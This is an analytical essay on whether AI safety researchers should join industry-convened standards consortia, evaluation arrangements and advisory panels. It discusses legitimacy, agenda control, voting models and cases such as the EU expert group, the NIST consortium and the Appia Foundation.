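# Whether safety researchers should join AI standards and evaluation bodies convened by industry

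## What industry-convened bodies are and what makes one legitimate

An industry-convened body is a standards group, evaluation arrangement or advisory panel set up, funded or controlled by the companies it concerns. AI developers have convened such bodies since at least 2016. They use these bodies to agree on safety practices, open their models to outside testing and get advice, and they invite independent researchers and civil society groups to take part.

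An invitation to join an industry-convened body puts a researcher in an awkward position, because the company that pays for the work is also the one being judged. A researcher who accepts may get a say in how developers test a model before release, and may see evidence that is hidden from outsiders. The company gets expertise and the use of the researcher's name. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust in the company's evaluations and safeguards as one aim of inviting outside experts. The endorsement effect is the trust a body gains because a respected person or group belongs to it, which can happen even if the new member changes nothing.

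These bodies often depend on industry money for practical reasons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that an organisation able to test the most powerful models would need substantial funding, probably most of it from industry, to attract technical talent and pay for computing power (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Developers also hold the models and decide who may look inside them, so a researcher who refused all company money and permission could study few of the leading closed models in any depth.

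### Three kinds of body

A standard is an agreed, written specification of how people should build, test or manage something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A standards consortium is a group of organisations, mostly companies, that writes standards together. The members agree on the text, typically in working groups and under voting rules that the founders wrote. Outsiders don't have to follow the standard, and usually members don't either, so a company may help draft a test and then decline to run it. The Appia Foundation is an example of a standards consortium. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it with thirteen initial members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

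An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer manages its risks. In an evaluation arrangement, a developer agrees to let an outside organisation run such tests or review the developer's own. The result is a set of findings about one model or company. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the intended use as developers testing, fixing and testing again before deciding whether to release.

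The assessor judges what the evidence shows, but the developer controls what evidence the assessor gets and, under some agreements, what the assessor may publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the write-up, as METR (2026) disclosed in the write-up's opening lines. Even when a critical finding is published, the assessor can't make the developer act on it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) said publicly that this section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That could lower readers' opinion of the report, but METR had no authority to make Anthropic change it.

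An advisory panel gives opinions, generally on questions the convenor picks. Its members control the content of their advice, but the convenor decides how to act on it and whether anyone else can read it. This is the easiest kind of body to ignore, because the convenor can reject a recommendation without leaving a record unless the charter requires it to publish the advice or reply to it.

In practice, bodies mix these jobs. A consortium may also run tests, and an evaluator may end up advising a company on how to fix the problems it found. It is therefore more useful to judge a seat by whether it carries a vote on a text, a right to publish findings, or only a chance to speak, rather than by the body's name.

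### Formal standards organisations and government groups

Formal standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do similar work but are not convened by industry. Their members are national bodies, which vote on standards. Under their shared rules, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. Companies have no vote of their own, but they send experts to write the drafts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI among the places where the company's staff take part.

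In a government-convened group, a ministry or agency chooses the members and sets the question. These groups also face disputes over membership. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a member on the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, called for a "balanced mix of business and civil society representatives" in AI policy work. Government bodies can also depend on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

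Who convenes a body probably matters most when something goes wrong. A researcher who thinks an ISO committee has broken its rules can ask a national standards body to appeal, and one who objects to a ministry's panel can go to members of parliament. In a consortium or a company panel, the people who hear a complaint may well work for the firms it concerns.

### From the Partnership on AI to the bodies of 2026

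Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote for DeepMind that the founders wanted a forum for open discussion, better public understanding of AI, and best practices on its harder ethical questions. Each of the five companies took a seat on a ten-member board, Fortune (2016) reported, and the founders said the group did not intend to lobby governments. Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also lists Apple as a founder, says six board members from nonprofits joined in 2017. This made the partnership a multi-stakeholder initiative, a voluntary rule-making body in which companies sit with civil society and sometimes governments. Companies pay dues and foundations give grants. In its report on 2025, Partnership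 on AI said 53% of its revenue was corporate and 47% philanthropic.

The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership only to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, so a university laboratory or nonprofit evaluator could not join. It defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models; read literally, this excludes every existing model. The founding companies kept control of the charter, governance and funding, but promised an advisory board with diverse perspectives and said they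 would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design. The Forum now describes itself as an industry-supported nonprofit and lists support for standards development among its core mandates.

The launch set off an argument about industry influence that has not changed much since. Fagan, a commentator whom Confino (2023) interviewed for Fortune, held that policymakers, not companies or nonprofits, are responsible for keeping undue influence out. That division of labour is reasonable where policymakers have the time and expertise to push back, but much less reassuring where they are waiting for industry to supply the expertise.

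Industry activity picked up in 2026. The Linux Foundation launched Appia in June to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can check. In September, NPR reported, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. That month Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. By mid-November two developers had brought in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

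### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A seat on a body that writes voluntary standards matters because those standards often gain force later, in ways the drafters don't control.

Law is the most obvious of these routes. A legislature can name a standard, or it can impose a general duty and let companies prove compliance by following a recognised text. The European Union took the second approach with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but according to Partnership on AI, the European Commission and the EU's AI Board confirmed that the code meets the requirements of the AI Act. Signing therefore gives developers a ready way to show compliance, which they would otherwise have to find for themselves. In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical.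 Under the government's guidance, Circular A-119, only bodies with openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus can produce such standards. Agencies may still adopt other private standards, so the guidance doesn't exclude a developer-run consortium, but it does give one a reason to improve its procedures.

Some governments have announced duties before anyone has worked out the details. In November 2026 the Australian government said it would require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and allow independent evaluation. The law firm Piper Alderman pointed out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement contained no draft legislation, start date or thresholds for which models count. Somebody will have to define a sufficient evaluation. Officials with a deadline will probably start from an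 existing text, and for now the people writing such texts are largely in consortia and evaluation agreements.

Contracts can also make a standard binding, without legislation. Suppose a bank buys an AI system and the purchase agreement requires it to conform to a standard. The vendor is in breach if the system falls short, so it demands evidence of conformity from the developer of the underlying model. Once enough buyers do this, a developer that rejects the standard loses sales. The Linux Foundation says that business partners already ask for evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts, and it designed Appia's specifications so that suppliers can pass their evidence down the chain to their customers.

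Insurers can also add pressure by charging more for a system that does not meet a standard, or by declining to cover it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla AI, said the company joined Appia because a common basis for proof lets underwriters price AI risk. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may also consider the industry's standards, although American courts have accepted since the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 that an entire industry can be careless.

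All of this makes the early drafting the valuable part, and it also makes a bad draft more harmful. A weak standard with legal or commercial force protects the companies that meet it and can hurt their competitors. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted the need for guardrails and said that the dispute was over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times. Gomez and everyone else in that dispute have a commercial interest in the answer.

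### Deserving acceptance and getting it

Gomez was raising a question of legitimacy, a word with two senses that are easy to confuse. The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined it as a generalised perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within some system of norms. A survey could measure legitimacy in this sense, because it depends on what an audience thinks. Political philosophers more often ask whether a body deserves acceptance, whatever people think of it. A body can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, as when a panel of famous names wins acceptance it doesn't deserve.

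The gap is wide in frontier AI because outsiders can check so little. Anthropic says it cannot publish all the information behind its safety work because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its remedy is to show that information to evaluators, who then share evidence and conclusions. This may well be the best arrangement available, but it means the public has to rely largely on the evaluator's reputation. When a well-regarded researcher joins a body, the endorsement effect can raise acceptance within days, but the body deserves that increase only if the researcher's presence changes what it does.

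Much of the vocabulary for discussing what makes a body legitimate comes from arguments about the European Union. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished government by the people from government for the people. A body has input legitimacy if it is acceptable because of who took part and whom they represent, and output legitimacy if it is acceptable because its results solve the problem. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added a stage between the two, throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair, open and accountable procedure.

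In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a panel of nine people to recommend how much help with dangerous biology a model may give before it needs stronger safeguards. Three of them work for the company, three are academic biologists and three come from public health charities. Company staff write every draft, send forty pages the night before each meeting and keep no minutes. The final document doesn't mention that two members disagreed. The panel does quite well on input but fails on throughput. It could still pass on output if its recommendation is about right.

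Schmidt argues that a bad procedure matters even when the results are good, because the three tests don't trade off evenly. Good results can make up for thin participation, and wide participation can make up for middling results, at least for a while. A sound procedure adds little legitimacy by itself, but a biased or secretive one discredits both the participation and the results. This seems right for the invented panel. Once the charities learn about the missing dissent, their participation looks token, and readers have reason to wonder what else the company left out.

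Procedure also matters because nobody can measure the quality of an AI safety standard before people have to decide whether to trust it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize test results to settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex. If a standard's quality will show only after years of use, or after an accident, people have to judge it for now by who wrote it and how. The new evaluation agreements have an obvious weakness here, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this as a concern about independence.

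Two cautions apply to the borrowed scheme. First, a standards consortium has no voters, unlike the European Union, so "the people" has to mean something like everyone the rules will affect, and no charity or professor has an obvious mandate to speak for that group. Second, it can reasonably be argued that input matters less for technical work, because a few engineers who know how tests go wrong may write a better test than a carefully balanced assembly would. A safety standard usually has to settle both how to measure a capability and how much risk is acceptable. The argument is strong for the first question but much weaker for the second, where engineering skill gives nobody a special claim to decide.

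### Voice and exit

A member who finds such faults can argue or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people react when a firm, party or state they belong to gets worse. A credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective, but where leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman argued that loyalty keeps people in the organisation long enough for voice to work. Safety and rights groups that joined the Partnership on AI were relying on voice. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, joined to work on safety-critical AI, and Access Now joined while saying that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

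Hirschman saw problems with both staying and leaving. Officials who stay to object can become house dissenters, whose views colleagues expect, hear politely and discount in advance. Leaving is a problem when the organisation's work affects everyone. A customer who switches car brands is rid of the old one, but a researcher who resigns from a standards body still lives under its standard and can no longer vote on it.

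## Finding out which questions the body may not ask

Voice and exit do little about a question that never comes up. An agenda is constrained when the body's remit rules out certain questions before members join. An invited researcher can often spot a constrained agenda by reading the body's charter, scope statement and list of working groups. These documents tend to read as if they covered everything, so the gaps are easier to see if the researcher first lists the questions that seem most important and then looks for each one.

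### Reading a charter for what is missing

A body's remit often leaves out whether a developer should build a system at all, and the verbs in the remit usually show this. In November 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, invited organisations to join a consortium on AI safety. The first task in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) was to write guidelines and develop tools for "developing or deploying AI in safe, secure, and trustworthy ways". A member could work on that for years without ever having reason to argue that nobody should build a particular system. Rules about testing each model also leave out the pace of development, because they apply equally to a company that releases one model a year and a company that releases ten.

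A standard's definitions determine whether it covers a company's internal use of a model before release. A developer can use a new model for its own coding and research long before customers see it, and a standard that applies only from "release" does not cover that period. Researchers can check for this gap by finding the earliest event that creates any duty under the standard.

The list of working groups tends to omit corporate governance, including who can overrule the safety team and what the board gets to see, since most of the groups are technical. A remit that covers only "frontier" or "catastrophic" risks excludes harms that are already occurring. Someone who lost a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm has been harmed by AI, but probably not by a frontier model.

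The 2023 notice is a good one to practise on because the safety organisations METR, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety all supported it, in statements that NIST published. Its nine tasks covered some existing harms, for example through tools for authenticating digital content, and NIST also wanted members with expertise in AI fairness. Tests for dangerous capabilities could have included models still in internal use, although no task mentioned such models. None of the tasks concerned whether to build a system, how fast to proceed, or how AI companies should govern themselves. So a body's agenda can be constrained even when its convenor is neither hostile to safety nor a company.

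It also matters who can change the remit later. On its page for applicants, NIST warns that the consortium's activities may change with agency and government priorities, and promises the complete list only to members. An applicant would be wise to ask for that list before signing.

### Agenda control as power

Keeping a question off the agenda is a way of exercising power that is hard to observe. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this argument in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), against political scientists who measured power in a community by checking who won when it made a decision. They pointed out that this method misses the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision. A group has that power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to airing a conflict publicly, consciously or not. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting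 and then sits through it in silence. The professor may fear seeming disloyal, or may believe that the proposal would only get lost in a committee, but either way the minutes would contain no disagreement.

Counting the proposals a company accepts is a poor way to judge who holds power on a safety panel if the company also controls what the panel may discuss. For example, the independent members might propose ten changes to a testing protocol and see nine accepted, yet know that the company would never have let them discuss its release schedule.

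*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) objects that the concept of a nondecision is too confused to be useful, because it fails to separate issues that someone covertly suppressed from issues that ordinary biases kept out. A missing working group is ambiguous in the same way. The convenor may have vetoed it, or the founders may have been engineers who never thought of it. Silence alone is not enough reason to assume a veto. A simple way to find out is to request the group in writing, since the convenor can easily fix an oversight and a refusal would leave evidence.

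### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes how much the sole right to make proposals is worth in local referendums on public spending. Officials propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject, and a fallback applies if they reject it. Voters approve any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, so officials propose whichever of those budgets they themselves like best. In a standards or evaluation body, the fallback is the rule or practice that applies if the body agrees on nothing.

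The same logic applies to a safety standard. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, and companies will stay at their current level of 10 if a consortium agrees on nothing. The median member, with as many members wanting a stricter standard as a laxer one, wants 70. The convenor wants 30 and is the only one who can put a text to the vote. Everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal.

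The convenor proposes a strictness of 30, and the alternative is 10. The median member wants 70 but votes yes, because 30 is closer to 70 than 10 is. Everyone else who wants more than 20, the midpoint between the two options, also votes yes. The standard passes easily at 30, even though at least half the members want something more than twice as strict.

Now suppose the consortium recruits enough strict safety researchers to move the median to 90. The result doesn't change, because the new members also prefer 30 to 10. A law that set the fallback at 50 would change it, because the median member would reject 30, and the best the convenor could do is leave the 50 in place.

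| Fallback | Median member wants | Median member accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| 25 | 70 | 25 to 100 | 30 |
| 50 | 70 | 50 to 90 | 50 |
| 50 | 35 | 20 to 50 | 30 |

The third row shows legislators that a legal minimum can be too low to matter. A minimum of 25 has no effect here because the convenor already wanted a higher standard. The last row shows that strict members matter when the consortium's text can replace the legal rule and most members are lax. The lax members can then vote the standard back down to 30, and strict members can block that. In this model, strict members are therefore more useful for defending a good fallback than for improving on a bad one.

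Some evidence from school budget votes suggests that fallbacks matter this much in practice. Before 1987, Oregon school districts whose voters rejected a proposed levy often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. The comparison supports little beyond the importance of the fallback, because the officials wanted more spending than the voters did, whereas the convenor in the example wants less strictness than the members.

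Romer and Rosenthal modelled a single vote with full information, and they left out coalitions and vote-trading. Relaxing these assumptions helps the members, though not always by as much as one might hope:

- **Amendments.** If any member may amend the text, someone can propose 70, which beats 30. A convenor who sees this coming may prefer to produce no standard at all, since 10 is closer to 30 than 70 is. Members who win the right to amend should therefore check whether the convenor can still withdraw the text.
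- **Repeated dealings.** Members might reject 30 this year in the hope of a better offer next year. That makes sense for a body that will write many standards, but it is riskier if its first text is likely to end up in law.
- **Collective refusal.** If enough members to block the vote commit themselves to rejecting anything below 45, the convenor should offer 45, which is closer to its ideal than 10 is. The trouble is that on the day of the vote each of them still prefers 30 to 10. The threat is credible only if backing down would cost them something, as it might after a public pledge.

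A real convenor also wants members' names as well as their votes, which the model ignores.

### Red lines in the EU's expert group

Two documented cases show scopes narrowing. Governments convened both bodies, so the cases are only indirect evidence about what companies would do.

In 2018 the European Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. The recommendations were to include advice on "how to strengthen Europe's competitiveness in AI", according to AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the group, listed "red lines", or prohibitions, among the guidelines' intended contents in slides for the European Parliament (Metzinger, 2019).

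Metzinger told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of defining "red lines", or things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops, and their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments until 1 February. In the slides, dated 19 March, Metzinger told the Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The final guidelines, published on 8 April, did not use the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They referred instead to "concerns" and "tensions", which developers should weigh and document.

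Metzinger blamed the industry members, who together with their lobbying associations held half the seats. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave the same account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to answer Klöver and Fanta on this point, but in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she praised the result as a breakthrough by a very diverse group. Haggstrom, who had helped to draft text that the group didn't adopt, sided with Metzinger in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). It is easy to check that the red lines were removed, but the account of who removed them comes mainly from people who lost the argument.

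Industry does not seem to have caused the other large cut. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed in, and that it shrank to a footnote saying many members considered such risks unrealistic. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought the group should not ignore them. If Dignum and Floridi feared that speculation would discredit the rest of the document, their worry was reasonable. Still, experts can be wrong about which questions are too far-fetched to discuss. The footnote's examples included superintelligence, and by late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that it was coming soon, according to Giella (2026), in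 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, the philosopher Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise that was nothing to be proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Access Now, whose analyst Fanny Hidvegi sat on the group, responded by urging the Commission to set red lines itself. Daniel Leufer, also of Access Now, later defended the organisation's record inside the group, saying that it had criticised the industry's dominance and pushed for regulation (*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*).

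The prohibitions came back in June 2019, when the group's second document called for a ban on AI-based risk scoring and for limits on mass surveillance. Much of the rest only recommended further study, as Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) complained. After the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, ethics experts from the group wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had mostly ignored their detailed proposals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then prohibited some forms of social scoring. It is hard to tell how much the group contributed to that, but losing the red lines in a voluntary document clearly did not keep prohibitions out of the law.

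The original plan included red lines, but members removed them during drafting, so even a careful reading of the plan would not have predicted the outcome. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group also suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. This delayed discussion of binding rules for months without anyone having to oppose it. A prospective member should therefore find out who can delete a section or postpone a topic, and whether the minutes will record those decisions.

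### The changing remit of the NIST consortium

Members joined the NIST consortium when its stated purpose, in the 2023 notice, was to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the consortium. By March NIST had sent members a new agreement, according to a WIRED report republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and also dropped work on authenticating content and labelling synthetic content. It added a priority on reducing "ideological bias" and asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

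One researcher, speaking anonymously for fear of reprisal, predicted that the changes would make AI more unfair and unsafe. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit working with the institute, said that the changes came more or less directly from the White House and that rewriting the plan was necessary for the institute to survive. WIRED added that the new wording might not much affect most researchers' work.

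On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widened its remit to cover innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The amendment was a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the kind Romer and Rosenthal described, since a member who refused would presumably lose the seat.

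The omissions are easiest to see in the list of skills wanted from members, which had seventeen entries in 2023 and has eleven in the version that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. Besides the three entries that WIRED reported, NIST removed trustworthy AI, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods. It added only security vulnerabilities. The 2023 notice also promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and the corresponding sentence on the current page omits those words.

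The current page gives the purpose as promoting the development of "super intelligence", which is a much smaller change than it sounds. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use that term for everything the law already defines as artificial intelligence. The removal of "safe and trustworthy" from the statement of purpose is a real change, and it predates the order.

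NIST has continued some safety work despite deleting the word from a skills list. The consortium's six task groups include one on annotating AI risks, one on misinformation and flawed reasoning in language models, and one on chemical and biological security, which NIST revived from the earlier consortium. Authenticating digital content is again a focus area, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026).

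Outsiders can't tell how far apart they are in this case. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments at the time of the relaunch, so there are no outputs to compare before and after. Members can't easily fill the gap. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that the amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to one set paragraph, and asks them to send op-eds to the agency for clearance. A member who thought the remit now left out something important would have trouble saying so in public while keeping the seat.

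### Narrow remits and misleading ones

A body still does not have to examine everything. People who know how to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack may have no special insight into how a company should pay its executives, and a group that tries to cover both will probably do one badly.

A narrow remit also lets people work together when they disagree about larger matters. Someone who thinks companies should stop building more powerful models can still help design a better test for deception with someone who thinks they should continue. They would never get to the test if they first had to settle whether to build the models.

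Another argument for a controlled agenda is speed. Romer and Rosenthal worried about the effect of controlled agendas on efficiency, but noted that they always produce a decision and seem to keep the time and effort of deciding low. Open majority voting can fail to settle, with a first option beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. The argument for speed is fair when developers are releasing models every few months and any test would be better than none, just as the members in the example above prefer 30 to 10.

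Competition law gives companies another reason to exclude some subjects. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions agreements that limit or control technical development. Rivals who used a consortium to agree to delay their next models could be breaking both. These laws bear on the pace of development, and perhaps on joint decisions not to build something, but they give no obvious reason to exclude internal use, the governance of each company or harms already occurring. Even on pace, independent members could study the evidence and advise governments without the companies agreeing to anything among themselves.

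A narrow remit misleads readers when they take a finding about one question as an answer to another. A practical test is whether the body's reports state what it did not examine. If a panel reports that a model "met the safety standard" after checking only whether the released version helps with biological weapons, an honest summary would say beside that conclusion that the panel did not examine the company's internal use of the model or whether releasing it was wise. A general remark that no assessment can cover every risk is not enough, because it is as true of a thorough assessment as of a poor one. It also helps if the panel discloses who excluded a question, because readers may judge a convenor's veto differently from a panel's own decision that it lacked the expertise.

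When the UK government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said explicitly that the institute would no longer focus on issues such as bias and disinformation, Fortune (2025) reported. People who think that was a bad decision at least know to take a complaint about bias elsewhere. The EU guidelines were fairly open about long-term risks, where the footnote at least recorded a disagreement, but less open about red lines, where readers had to learn from Metzinger and Pachl what had been removed. The NIST consortium is the least open, because it gives the full list of its activities only to members and restricts what they can say about it.

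Admitting that a question has been left out does not get it answered, however. If every developer-funded body openly excludes internal use, it may go unexamined. Before accepting a narrow remit, a researcher should find out whether anyone else with access to the evidence is working on the questions it leaves out.

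## Checking who sits, who drafts and who pays

A body with a broad remit can still give its independent members little influence over its decisions. Their influence depends on the voting rules, who writes the drafts, and who can afford to attend meetings. The charter and membership agreement usually settle most of this, and a researcher can ask about the rest before accepting.

### What to look up, and in what order

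The first things to check are who may join and what membership costs. Consortia often sell several grades of membership, and the cheaper ones may carry no say in running the body. In one project of the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation affiliate that hosts standards work, steering members may sit on the steering committee, while general members may only join working groups. Newcomers to that project also need the steering committee's approval. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, national standards bodies also typically charge a fee to join the committees that decide the country's vote.

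The next thing to check is who can vote and on what, because a member who can vote on the wording of a test may have no vote on the work programme or the final text.

Writing the first draft of a standard can matter more than voting on it. Members spend most of their time reacting to the draft, so whoever writes it decides what everyone else has to argue against. In *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, described how companies get this advantage. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company can submit its existing internal policy, knowing that the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less it will have to change.

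Vetoes are harder to spot because many standards bodies decide by consensus. This generally means that no important group keeps up a serious objection, a weaker condition than unanimity. The chair or the convenor of the working group usually judges whether an objection is serious enough, so it helps to know who appoints the chair and whether the members can replace them. Sometimes an outsider also holds a veto, such as a regulator who must approve the text before it has legal effect.

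The last check is who pays for members' time, which often changes the answers to all the others. Suppose a committee has twelve company employees who each spend 20 hours a week on it, and twelve charity volunteers who can each spare two. The seats are evenly split, but the companies supply 240 of the 264 weekly hours, or 91%. Adding twelve more volunteers would give the charities two-thirds of the seats but only 17% of the hours. Paying two of the original volunteers to work 20 hours a week would instead raise the charities' share of the hours to 20% without adding seats.

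One well-prepared objector can sometimes stop a bad clause, so influence doesn't depend only on hours spent. But the objector still has to have read the clause and attended the meeting where it came up.

A headcount can also mislead because the people counted may not be independent. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points in a meeting, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager".

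### Being informed, being consulted and sharing the decision

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. The ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called degrees of tokenism. Citizens hold real power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

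A researcher who gets a finished standard and an invitation to a webinar about it has been informed, while one who may comment on a draft has been consulted. Placation is easy to mistake for power because it comes with a seat, such as one on an advisory panel whose advice the hosts can ignore. Partnership begins when the hosts need the other side's agreement to go ahead. If the body could publish a text even though every independent member objected, those members are at best advisers.

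Arnstein also noticed that groups need money to use the power they formally hold. In her account, partnership worked best where citizens' groups could pay their leaders for their time and hire their own technical staff and lawyers.

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes a related criticism of participation in AI. It distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fair. Much participation in AI is unpaid and unacknowledged work, such as the labelling that web users do when they prove they are human. Consultation tends to be brief and tied to one project. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected gain some power over the design. These distinctions add to Arnstein's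 scheme, because a charity could in principle have a vote and still be doing free quality control for a company.

The higher rungs aren't always better. A biologist who is expert in one kind of test may reasonably prefer to be consulted only on that test. Arnstein admitted that the eight rungs were a simplification and that neither the powerful nor the powerless were a uniform group. Problems arise when a body gives participants a different rung from the one it described.

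### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, launched on 17 June 2026, shows how much a founding list can and can't tell an outsider. Appia Foundation groups its thirteen founders by their place in the AI business:

| Type | Founding members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that put AI to use | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens | 6 |
| Providers of models, platforms and computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 4 |
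| Firms that test, assess or certify | Naaia, Nemko | 2 |
| Insurers | Armilla AI | 1 |
| Universities, governments, civil society | none | 0 |

The thirteen companies don't all want the same thing. Siemens and Mastercard buy from model providers and may well want stricter evidence from them, and an insurer loses money if the evidence is worthless. Those interests are a real check on Google and OpenAI. But the people on whom AI systems are used have no seat, and no member has the job of speaking for them. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said at the launch that AI now makes decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools, and that those people deserve systems assessed against criteria that hold up.

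The assessors also have their own interests. Nemko Digital (2026), which sells help with AI regulation and certification, told customers that Appia's specifications would strengthen every part of its business.

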